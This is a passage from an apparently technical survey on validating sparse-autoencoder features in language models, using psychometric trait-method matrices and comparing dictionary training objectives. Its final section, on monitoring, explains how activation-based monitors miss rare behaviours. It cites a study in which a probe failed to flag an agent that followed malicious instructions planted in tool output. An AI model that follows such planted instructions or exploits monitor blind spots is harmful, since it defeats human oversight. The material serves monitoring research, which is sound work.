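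| Backtracking, no cues | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | (0.41) | | |
| Hesitation, no cues | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.32 | (0.58) | |
| Danger, no cues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.09 | (0.73) |

The danger feature passes and the backtracking feature fails:

| Criterion | Danger feature | Backtracking feature |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.66: pass | 0.20: above zero, but weak |
| Separation across methods | 0.66 against at most 0.04: pass | 0.20 against 0.38: fail |
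| Separation within a method | 0.66 against at most 0.18: pass | 0.20 against 0.55 and 0.32: fail |

The backtracking feature's two measures correlate at 0.20, which is better than chance, since the standard error with 192 scenarios is about 0.07. Someone who tested only this feature might report a small but significant effect and miss the comparison with hesitation. The backtracking feature's response to prose with cues correlates more strongly with the hesitation feature's response to prose without cues (0.38) than with its own response to that prose (0.20). A detector for "wait" would behave like this, because characters say "wait" when they hesitate as well as when they turn back.

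The backtracking feature's low reliability in prose without cues, 0.41, doesn't explain why it correlates less with itself than with hesitation. Dividing each correlation by the highest value the reliabilities allow gives 0.20/√(0.66 × 0.41) = 0.38 for backtracking with itself and 0.38/√(0.66 × 0.58) = 0.61 for backtracking with hesitation, which widens the gap from 0.18 to 0.23.

The pattern of relations is stable, since backtracking and hesitation are the most closely related pair within each rendering and between the two. This stability counts against the features, although in psychology it would count in their favour. The scenarios contain no correlation between the two concepts, so at least one feature must consistently respond to both.

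The matrix alone doesn't identify which feature is at fault. The hesitation feature's correlation with itself across methods is 0.51, just below its correlation of 0.55 with the backtracking feature in prose with cues, so strictly it fails too. Comparing each feature with the levels that the writers assigned can show which one is mislabeled. Suppose that in prose with cues the hesitation feature correlates at 0.7 with the level of hesitation and at 0 with the level of backtracking, while the backtracking feature correlates at 0.5 with the level of hesitation and 0.4 with the level of backtracking. Then the hesitation feature is sound, and only the backtracking feature needs a new label.

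The other renderings help locate the cause of a failure. If the backtracking feature correlated at 0.7 between cued prose and a bulleted version that kept the cues, the missing cue words would be a better explanation for the 0.20 correlation than a general sensitivity to form.

However, correlations don't reflect the overall level of activation. The imaginary feature that scored half as high in Serbian Cyrillic as in English would correlate perfectly between the two, despite missing weak cases in Cyrillic. The matrix therefore supplements miss rates.

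### Measuring a concept with different instruments

The methods can also be different instruments applied to the same texts, namely an SAE feature, a supervised probe and human ratings, but researchers would use this design to answer a different question.

| | Renderings as methods | Instruments as methods |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The feature | The texts |
| What agreement supports | The feature follows something that survives the change of form | The instruments respond to the same thing in these texts |
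| What it can miss | A cue present in every rendering | A cue to which every instrument responds |

If every text about backtracking contains "wait", a word detector, a probe and a hurried human rater may all give the same results. Comparing instruments can therefore show whether a feature matches its label on a given set of texts, but it can't show that the feature responds to meaning unless the concept and its cues sometimes appear separately in those texts.

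Campbell and Fiske list three possible causes of disagreement between two methods: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. A third method helps distinguish them. If the probe agrees with human ratings but the feature agrees with neither, the feature probably doesn't measure the trait. If no two methods agree, "backtracking" may cover several things, such as changing a route and abandoning a line of proof.

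Each instrument also needs its own reliability estimate. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits its data into two halves, estimates a sentiment direction from each, and compares the two. It keeps all texts on one topic in the same half, because a topic shared between the halves could make the two directions look more alike than they should.

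The closest published case on a model's internals uses probes instead of SAE features. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models during conversations, using a linear probe for each state and the model's own rating from 0 to 9. If both methods measured the same four states, each rating should have had its strongest association with the probe for the same state. This happened in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

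The ratings were slightly more specific to their own probes than in a control that shuffled the probes among the states. The probes also passed separate checks, and their directions were only moderately similar, so the failure is not simply due to the four probes being copies of one another. Without the comparisons between different states, the significant associations between ratings and their own probes would have looked like validation.

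Using a language model in place of human raters is cheaper but risky. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, filled in a trait-method matrix for ratings of machine-written summaries, with four qualities as traits and three experts as methods. Different experts' ratings of the same quality usually correlated more strongly than one expert's ratings of different qualities, although coherence and relevance were hard to separate. GPT-4's coherence ratings did worse, correlating at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence but at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and relevance.

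Correlations should also be computed across texts, not across traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two programs that score psychological traits in online posts. Across posts, the programs' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Within a single post, however, their scores correlated at 0.71 across traits, which the paper interprets as the same constructs with different calibrations. This is doubtful, because a linear difference in calibration would leave the correlations across posts unchanged. If both programs give most posts high scores on some traits and low scores on others, their scores will correlate within a post even if their scores for each trait are unrelated across posts. Features have the same problem, since some fire more strongly than others on almost any text.

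### Matrices for model components

Mechanistic Validity, an online project that applies measurement theory to claims about models' internals, has adapted the matrix for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuits are the traits, and the tools for finding them are the methods.

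The project measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, as Karne did for sets of active features. In its worked example, one tool finds 26 attention heads and another finds 24, with 20 in common, so the index is 20/30 = 0.67. By convention, the project treats values above 0.6 between independent tools as strong convergence and values below 0.3 as a warning.

Its formula requires two tools to agree more about the same circuit than about different circuits, which tests separation across methods. The accompanying example compares this agreement with the overlap between two circuits found by one tool, which tests separation within a method. A tool that always returns the same busy components will fail the second test even if it passes the first, so anyone using the framework should report both.

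Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features also contains a matrix, but it is nearly empty. It has one concept and four methods: two SAEs trained with different seeds, a probe, and an analysis of the model's weights. Only the two SAEs have been compared, and the project reports low to moderate overlap for most features. Like any retraining test, that comparison concerns reliability more than validity. With only one concept, even a completed matrix would contain no discriminant evidence. The project acknowledges this gap, noting that researchers rarely test whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm or fiction.

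### Factor models and formal tests

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Later psychologists fitted factor models that estimate the trait and method parts directly. The standard version extends the wording-factor model that Vispoel and colleagues used, so that the score for trait t measured by method m is

x = λTₜ + γMₘ + e

where M is a factor for the method, such as a rendering, in place of the wording factor. Here the traits may correlate with one another, and so may the methods.

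This model needs more data than the worked example has. Three features in two renderings give 21 variances and covariances, but the model has 22 unknowns: 6 trait loadings, 6 method loadings, 6 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 1 between methods. With all four renderings there are 78 variances and covariances for 45 unknowns.

Even with enough equations, the model may not give a usable answer. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the estimation often fails to converge or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data designed to fit the model. Simpler versions, such as those that forbid correlations between methods or omit one method factor, are more stable but represent method effects less fully. Experts disagree about which version to use.

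The case where all loadings equal 1 shows one source of the difficulty. Apart from error, the covariance between two scores is then the covariance of their traits plus the covariance of their methods. Adding 0.1 to every trait variance and covariance and subtracting 0.1 from every method variance and covariance leaves these sums unchanged, so no sample, however large, can determine how much of the general correlation is due to traits and how much to methods.

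Campbell and Fiske describe a real test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. In one analysis, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for a little over 21%, and their content for a little over 11%. The general factor could be practical knowledge useful in both subjects, or skill at multiple-choice tests. For features, the scenario design removes much of this ambiguity because the researchers know how strongly the concepts correlate.

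Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the original comparisons but applies them to correlations corrected for measurement error. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items where possible, then test each criterion as a difference between correlations, with a standard error. They also treat traits and methods symmetrically. They list five guidelines instead of four because they separate the pattern of correlations from their average size.

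They applied this to 18,047 eighth-grade students, with five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in five school subjects. Measures of the same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. Achievement was well above that average, correlating at about 0.7 to 0.8 between subjects, so the achievement scores hardly distinguished the subjects.

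For features, several texts per scenario and rendering would replace the several items, and resampling the scenarios would give standard errors. This approach also seems more useful than the full factor model because, as Marsh and colleagues point out, standard factor models add trait and method effects together and can't detect a method that affects one trait differently from the others. Removing "wait" may be such a method, since it could turn off the backtracking feature without changing the danger feature.

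The stable-pattern criterion can also be measured as the correlation between two lists of trait correlations. In the worked example it is 0.94 between the two renderings, but each list has only three entries, so the figure means little. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 16 directions, one for each subscale of a set of psychological tests. The agreement between the directions' similarities and the correlations among people's scores was as high as 0.66 in a large instruction-tuned model, but no more than 0.14 in base models. The human data come from a single sample of Taiwanese students. A matching pattern also can't show that each direction measures its own subscale, because errors with the same pattern would match too.

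### Objections to the matrix

Methods are never fully independent. All four renderings describe the same scenario and pass through the same model, and an SAE and a probe use the same activations. Campbell and Fiske argue that independence is a matter of degree, and that overlap between methods raises correlations between different traits as well as within the same trait. In their invented matrix, trait A correlates with itself at 0.57 across methods 1 and 2, and with trait B at 0.22. Across methods 2 and 3, which overlap, its same-trait correlation rises to 0.67 and its correlations with trait B rise to 0.42 and 0.43. The same-trait correlation is still clearly higher, so relative validity can still be seen.

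This reply works only if the overlap affects all the traits. A cue that belongs to one concept and appears in every rendering raises only that concept's same-trait correlations, which makes the feature look better than it is. This is another reason to leave the cues out of at least one rendering. Mechanistic Validity gives a useful rule for instruments: the methods should differ in their major assumptions, and none should use another's output as input. A probe trained on texts that the SAE feature selected would violate this rule.

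Another objection is that analysts can disagree about what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske accept this and demonstrate it with a study of social intelligence. They first treat social intelligence and mental alertness as traits, and three kinds of subtest (memory, comprehension and vocabulary) as methods. The measures of social intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, which gave no support for a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske swapped traits and methods in the same data, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity as traits, at 0.48 and 0.47. Marsh and colleagues add that the swap exactly reverses one of the comparisons. If the same trait in two subjects correlates 0.16 higher than two traits in one subject, that difference becomes -0.16 when the subjects are treated as traits.

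The claim in a feature's label determines what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Language is a method if the label is "backtracking", but it is part of the trait if the label is "backtracking in English". A feature that responds to bulleted layout fails as a measure of planning but may pass in a matrix with layouts as traits and topics as methods. Researchers should therefore use the written claim to assign traits and methods before they see the results.

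Because most features are zero on most texts, a few large values can dominate a correlation. Suppose a feature's activations in two renderings are unrelated on 191 of the 192 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1. If its activation on the remaining scenario is 50 in both renderings, the correlation is 0.93. The problem would be worse on ordinary web text, where few passages contain any given concept.

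The scenario design helps because each concept is present in three-quarters of the scenarios. Rank correlations limit the influence of extreme values, and Xiao and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for their expert ratings. They also recommend factor models for ordered categories when scores are skewed, but these usually rely on the same normality assumption that makes tetrachoric correlations doubtful for features. Using scores from before the feature's cut-off is applied avoids many of the zeros.

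Long or eventful texts may also raise the maximum activation of every feature. Correcting for this by subtracting each text's average across features changes the correlations in a misleading way. *EviDial* (2026) applied a similar correction to a matrix of nine symptoms of depression and five methods, and the average correlation between different symptoms within a method fell from 0.31 to −0.07. The distortion is much larger with only three features. If they are unrelated and equally variable, subtracting their average makes every correlation between them −0.5. Writing all the texts to about the same length avoids part of the problem without distorting the correlations.

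## Training dictionaries that favour meaning over form

Someone whose features mostly fail these tests can retrain the dictionary with an objective that makes surface form less useful. An ordinary SAE rebuilds every token's activation, so it gains from features for commas and common words. Tokenized SAEs reduce that gain by supplying the token's identity for free. Other objectives change what the dictionary encodes or what it has to produce, and each relies on an assumption about how meaning differs from form:

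| Dictionary | What it encodes | What it has to produce | Assumption about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | One token's activation | The same activation, with part of the code similar to the previous token's | Meaning changes slowly from token to token |
| Mean-Chunk, turn-averaged SAE | The average activation over a span of text | The same average | Meaning affects many tokens in a span |
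| Cross-Chunk | The average activation over a span | The average of a neighbouring span | Neighbouring passages share meaning but not wording |
| Step-level SAE | One step of reasoning, with the steps before it | The exact words of the step | What matters in a step is what it adds to the context |

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy". A feature for plant biology should stay active through the whole sentence, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words such as "plants". They therefore divide the dictionary into a high-level part, with 20% of the features, and a low-level part with the rest. The loss is

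L = Σ(‖x − x̂ₕ‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²) + αC

where x̂ₕ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and x̂ the reconstruction from all of them. The high-level part must therefore explain as much of the activation as it can, and the low-level part fills in what remains. C is a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity within matched pairs and difference between mismatched ones. Training takes a batch of N tokens from different texts, each with the token just before it. If zᵢ stands for the high-level activations at token i, z′ᵢ for those at the token before it, and s for cosine similarity, then

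C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)] − (the same with z and z′ exchanged)

The numerator rewards features that stay the same from one token to the next. The denominator penalizes features that are also the same in other texts. Without this penalty, a constant code would be ideal. C does not apply to the low-level features.

Suppose a batch has two texts, an English article about volcanoes and a Serbian recipe in Cyrillic. With invented similarities, the loss is:

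| What the high-level features track | Similarity to the text's own previous token | Similarity to the other text's token | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.39 |
| Nothing (the code is constant) | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| The subject | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| The script | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |

The loss favours a text's subject over its individual words, as intended, but it favours the script even more. A script, programming language or page template is at least as constant within a text as the subject is, and also differs between texts.

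### How far the two parts separate meaning from syntax

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with ordinary SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. Like temporal SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, but they have no contrastive loss. The researchers trained probes on the features to predict three properties of tokens in exam questions: the question's subject category (semantics), which question the token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). The temporal SAEs did clearly better than the others on semantics and context, and about as well on syntax.

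Separate probes on each part show that the high-level features carry more of the semantic and contextual information. But Bhalla and colleagues found syntactic information spread equally over both parts, whereas in the Matryoshka SAE most of it was in the first part. The contrastive loss therefore shifted some syntax into the low-level part, but much of it stayed in the high-level part, so a feature's place there is not evidence that it is semantic. For example, one feature in the Gemma dictionary has the label "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning. Judging by its number, this feature is in the high-level part.

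The high-level features were also smoother. In Gemma, their largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the low-level features. The Matryoshka SAE had the opposite pattern, with 0.15 for high-level features and 0.12 for low-level ones. This confirms that the loss worked, but the loss rewards smoothness directly, so the result is weak evidence about meaning.

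One variation on the training matched each token with a random token from up to 24 positions back, rather than with the previous token. Accuracy on semantic probing fell by 2 percentage points and accuracy on syntax by 10, while accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11. This suggests that longer persistence does not mean more meaning. Training features to persist for longer made them better at recognizing a particular text, but not its subject.

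The change barely worsened results on standard measures. In Gemma, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations and the ordinary one 76%, and both had an average label score of 0.83. The label scores were the same even though the probe results differed, so label scores are a poor guide to whether retraining has helped. Absorption did not improve either, at 0.24 for the temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE.

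In a case study, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that distinguish rejected from preferred responses in a harmlessness dataset. Using a temporal SAE, they found features for crime and violence, but also for "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". The activity of the last two tracked response length, and rejected responses averaged 49 tokens while preferred ones averaged 38. Finding this bias in the data was useful, but it also means that features trained for consistency can still track form.

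### Averaging over a span

Wang and colleagues instead give each span of text a single code. They call a run of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens a chunk, and average the model's activations over it. Their Mean-Chunk dictionary encodes this average and rebuilds it. Averaging weakens whatever occurs at only a few tokens, as these invented contributions to the average show:

| Property of the text | Strength and extent | 32 tokens | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
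|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 at every token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The word "wait" | 8 at one token | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A brief change of course | 4 at eight tokens | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Bulleted layout | 8 at every sixteenth token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging over a long chunk nearly erases a single word such as "wait", which removes most of the reward for learning a feature that detects it. But it dilutes a brief change of course just as much, and it doesn't dilute bullet formatting that runs through the whole chunk. Averaging separates what is widespread from what is local, so it helps isolate meaning only to the extent that meaning is widespread and form is local.

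### Why predicting a neighbour drops wording

Training a dictionary to reconstruct a chunk's average activation still rewards it for encoding any details of wording that survive the averaging. Cross-Chunk removes much of this reward by encoding one chunk and predicting the average activation of the chunk next to it. The model processes the two chunks separately, so neither chunk's activations contain information from the other's text.

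A simple calculation shows the effect. Let u be one component of a chunk's average activation, such as its subject or a favourite phrase, with mean 0 and variance v. The same component in the neighbouring chunk, u′, has the same variance, and the two correlate at ρ. A feature that captures u removes an error of v when the task is to rebuild the chunk. When the task is to predict the neighbour, the best linear guess for u′ is ρu, which leaves an error of v(1 − ρ²). The feature therefore removes only ρ²v. With invented values:

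| Component | Variance v | Correlation ρ with the neighbour | Error removed by rebuilding | Error removed by predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage's own wording | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Subject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A change of course | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Layout | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If a dictionary has room for either the wording or the subject but not both, Mean-Chunk learns the wording and Cross-Chunk learns the subject. But predicting the neighbouring passage gives almost no reward for learning a concept that appears in only one of the two passages, while it still fully rewards learning a layout they share. Wang and colleagues trained a conventional neural network on the same task, and it explained 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average, so neighbouring passages have a lot in common. That figure doesn't show how much of what they share is subject matter and how much is style.

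A third design, Joint-Chunk, rebuilds a chunk from all of its features and predicts the neighbour from half of them.

### Results on Qwen3.5-9B-Base

Wang and colleagues trained all three designs on layer 21 of this model, along with an ordinary token-level SAE and a temporal one. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at once, and all of them used the same billion tokens of text. The main results are:

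| Test | Best chunk-level result | Token-level results |
|---|---|---|
| Random features that pass as high-level | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (ordinary), 16.8% (temporal) |
| Backtracking passages detected without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both) |
| Neighbouring passage found among the top five | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (temporal) |

The rubric for a high-level feature is the one with ten strongly activating texts and a language model as judge. Each text comes from a different document, and the judge does not know which kind of dictionary the feature came from. It assigns one of three levels:

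- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six texts.
- Level 1: one rule about surface form, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, is enough to explain at least eight.
- Level 2: one coherent semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passes only if it reaches level 2 and the judge finds that no single surface rule is sufficient. The judge may not count a broadly consistent topic as a concept. The thresholds leave some room for disagreement. If a stock phrase and a concept each cover seven texts, the result depends on whether the judge considers the phrase sufficient.

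With 1,000 features sampled from each dictionary, the 95% intervals are about 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk and 15% to 20% for the ordinary SAE, so feature sampling can't explain the gap, though retraining might change both figures. About two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still fail, so individual features need testing after retraining too. The temporal SAE's 16.8% may understate how well the method works, because four-fifths of the sampled features would come from its low-level part, which isn't trained to follow meaning. Scoring the high-level part separately would be a fairer test.

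The backtracking result is impressive, but the test was harder for the token-level dictionaries. In the passages without cues, the writer had to leave out words that had activated the token-level features, and the passages with cues but no backtracking had to include such words. No one identified the words that activated Mean-Chunk's feature and treated them the same way. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real searches will include passages without familiar cues. That is a good reason to value the 66%, which shows that Mean-Chunk's feature does not need those words, but the comparison with under 5% probably overstates the difference, since a fair test would remove each feature's own triggers.

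The passages also gave averaging an advantage, because the writer had to spread the backtracking over at least two chunks of 128 tokens. The result therefore provides little evidence about a single sentence such as "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" in the middle of a page on something else.

Temporal SAEs had the highest recall on the original reasoning passages, many of which contained cue words. They did much worse on a score that averages how often a feature fires on reasoning without cues and how often it stays inactive on cues without reasoning. A feature that never fires scores 50%, as does one that always fires. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, so the temporal features were responding to the cues. Joint-Chunk scored 59% to 64% with three different weights on predicting the neighbour, which is better than the token-level dictionaries but not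 far above 50%.

In the retrieval test, the dictionary had to match a chunk with another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks could share at most 10% of their combined vocabulary, which rules out simple word matching. Every dictionary did well compared with picking five candidates at random, which would succeed 0.7% of the time. But the other candidates came from other documents, which may differ in format, genre and author as well as subject. Cross-Chunk was also trained to predict one passage from its neighbour, so the retrieval test measures a skill it was trained on.

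Cross-Chunk was also best at assigning later arXiv papers to one of eight fields, with 82.9% correct. The temporal SAE separated the fields most clearly, with a silhouette score of 0.102 (higher is better), so the best objective depends on the task. Mean-Chunk had the most high-level features but the lowest silhouette score, 0.068, below the ordinary SAE's 0.086.

### Conversation turns and reasoning steps

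Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, applied the same idea as Mean-Chunk to chatbot conversations, averaging over each user or assistant turn. One reply gave 95, instead of 88, as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. On this reply, the turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the token-level dictionary's active features were only for digits and numerical reasoning. However, on an outline for a blog post about car safety, one of the active turn-averaged features was for outlines with Roman numerals, an aspect of layout that averaging does not remove.

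A language-model judge chose the turn-averaged feature list as the fuller description of a turn in 87.9% of comparisons. Four of the 24 properties in the judge's summary concern form, such as the text's structure and language, so this result doesn't measure meaning alone. When the judge had to pick the right text from ten using only the feature labels, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged features and up to 95.0% with the token-level features. Averaging discards specific words, which are useful for identifying a text.

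Step-level SAEs show that using a longer unit does not by itself remove form. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to compress one step of a solution into a sparse code, and a decoder that can see the earlier steps to reproduce the step word for word from that code. Because the decoder already has the context, the code should contain only what the step adds, but this includes its phrasing, which the decoder needs. A probe on the code predicted the length of steps in school mathematics problems with an error of about 2 tokens, compared with 28 for always guessing the average.

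The code also carries information about reasoning. On the same problems, it correctly predicted whether a step was right 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 70% for always giving the more common answer. On harder problems, though, a network that combined ordinary token-level features scored 86.9%, against 82.7% and 86.2% for the two step-level dictionaries.

Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the code to see what each part controlled. In one example, changing the dimensions that different solutions shared altered word choice and sentence structure. In another, swapping the dimensions unique to each solution altered the order of operations. Two illustrative cases are weak evidence, but in them the shared dimensions affected style and the unique ones affected reasoning, which is the opposite of the assumption behind temporal SAEs and Cross-Chunk.

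### A shared format also persists

Psychologists met the same difficulty with repeated testing. Response sets are stable over time, and the wording effects in the Rosenberg self-esteem scale lasted for years, so a stable score did not necessarily measure the intended trait. Campbell and Fiske would regard agreement between two adjacent tokens as reliability, because the two measurements are nearly identical. Two passages from one document are less alike, but they usually share an author, layout and language. Validity requires agreement between passages that share the concept but differ in author, layout and language.

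Wang and colleagues' measure of persistence can favour features that track page format. Persistence lift is the probability that a feature fires on both of two adjacent chunks, minus the probability that it fires on both of two chunks from different documents. Suppose a page template appears in 10% of documents, and a feature fires on every chunk of those documents and no others. It fires on both chunks in 10% of adjacent pairs and 1% of mixed pairs, so its lift is 9 percentage points. A backtracking feature that also fires on 10% of chunks, but on both chunks in only 2% of adjacent pairs, has a lift of 1 point. Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift of the dictionaries in the study, which could reflect subject matter, format or both.

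A better control would draw the mixed pairs from documents with the same layout, source and language. The template feature would then fire on both chunks of every mixed pair that uses the template, so its lift would disappear, while a feature for volcanoes would keep most of its lift.

The same idea could improve training if some of the neighbouring chunks in Cross-Chunk were replaced with translations or reformatted versions. Layout and language would no longer help to predict the neighbour, so ρ for those components would fall towards zero while ρ for the subject stayed high. This proposal is untested. It would require rewriting a lot of text, and any rewrite that lost the meaning would weaken the signal.

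### Other costs

An average doesn't show where in a span something happened. A Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking can flag a passage of 128 tokens but not the sentence where the writer backtracks. Applying such a dictionary to single tokens isn't a safe solution, because it wasn't trained on activations like theirs. When Der and colleagues did this with a turn-averaged dictionary, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, which is worse than outputting zeros. For the ordinary SAE, the squared error was 0.16 times the squared length.

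They also trained a nested dictionary, in which half of the features had to rebuild the turn's average and the full set had to rebuild each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.17 times the squared length, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's. But the judge preferred its feature lists in only 31.5% of comparisons, perhaps because only half of its features had to describe whole turns.

Most of the evidence for these methods also depends on language models as judges, and small changes to the judge can change the results substantially. Der and colleagues repeated their comparison with two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with and without the opening of its answer supplied. The turn-averaged features won 83% of comparisons with one version of Sonnet and 49% with the other. For Haiku, the figures were 63% and 83%. The researchers discarded the 49% result as a sign of an unreliable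 judge, which is plausible because the features won most comparisons with the other three versions. The size of the advantage is still uncertain, since even those three results range from 63% to 83%.

Labelling instructions can also make features look more semantic than they are. Wang and colleagues told their labelling model to describe a topic, style, intent or similar pattern, and not to look for a trigger token. A feature that detects the token "wait" would therefore get a label about hesitation or changes of plan. The separate rubric for high-level features explicitly accounts for surface rules, so it provides better evidence than the labels.

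### Which objective to choose

Mean-Chunk is the most promising choice for a property that extends over a paragraph or more, such as a sustained change of approach, with chunks no longer than the property usually lasts. Cross-Chunk suits subjects and document retrieval, but its objective discourages features for concepts that come and go. A temporal SAE or a nested dictionary keeps a code for every token, which helps if the exact position matters. The temporal SAE needs activations for pairs of tokens, so batches must be smaller for the same memory. Turn-averaged training takes little compute once the activations are available. One pass over 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

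None of these objectives has good evidence behind it for a brief event, such as a one-sentence change of course. Short chunks might work, or an ordinary dictionary trained on more examples of the event in varied wording. Whatever the objective, the new features need the same tests with cues, renderings and neighbouring concepts, and those tests should include texts that share a format but not a subject.

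## Deciding whether a feature may be used to monitor or steer a model

Psychometricians generally judge validity for a particular use of a test score, not for the test itself. An English vocabulary test may work well for placing pupils in reading groups but poorly for judging the reasoning of children who have just moved to an English-speaking country. A feature's validity also depends on its use. A feature that detects the word "wait" is good for counting how often a model writes that word, but it is a bad measure of backtracking.

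A feature can work for steering but fail for monitoring. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model that represented 32 properties with only eight numbers. Some pairs of properties ended up at opposite ends of one line, as if formal language had the direction d and informal language −d. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair. Because its encoder discards negative scores, the feature in this example would fire only on formal text, and a monitor for informality would miss every case. Subtracting d would still push the model towards informality. In five such pairs, steering moved the undetected property 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other properties on average.

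### Monitoring a rare behaviour

Suppose one text in 10,000 shows the behaviour that a monitor should catch. The feature fires on 66% of these texts, which is the detection rate that the Mean-Chunk dictionary reached on backtracking without cue words. A cue also sets it off in 2% of all other texts. In a second language, the feature misses twice as many cases. Apart from the 66%, the numbers are invented. For a million texts in each language, they give:

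| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Cases caught | 66 | 32 |
| Cases missed | 34 | 68 |
| False alarms | 19,998 | 19,998 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.33% | 0.16% |

Reviewers would read about 304 flagged texts for every real case in the first language and 626 in the second. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 per case they would read if they chose texts at random. For half of the flagged texts in the first language to be real cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.0066%, or about one text in 15,000.

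The monitor raises almost the same number of alarms in both languages (20,064 and 20,030) because nearly all of them are false. An operator who tracks only the number of alarms would therefore not notice that the monitor catches half as many cases in the second language. To detect this, the operator would need known examples of the behaviour in each language.

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive text above a random negative one. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. For example, a detector might score the 8% of harmless texts that contain a cue above every real case, and the other 92% below every real case. Its AUROC would be 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless texts would catch no real cases.

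Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar result in practice. A probe on the model's activations had to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao ran each case ten times and set the threshold on separate data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and so treats this result as insufficiently supported. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with visible information did better, catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

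The unit of counting matters too. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate p on each text and a conversation contains n harmless texts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

when the errors are independent. At 2% per text, a conversation of 20 texts has a 33% chance of a false alarm. Cues tend to recur within a conversation, which would lower that figure, but it can't fall below 2%. Someone who pays for reviews by the conversation needs the rate per conversation.

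Establishing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless texts, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 such texts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. By the same formula, a rate below 0.0066% requires about 45,400. Thousands of pages from one template would add little evidence because they aren't independent.

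### Features against simple probes

A team that already knows which concept it wants to detect can train a probe on the model's raw activations and skip the dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For the SAE approach, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For the raw activations, they used five standard methods.

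The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to those five methods would help. For each task, they selected one method using validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

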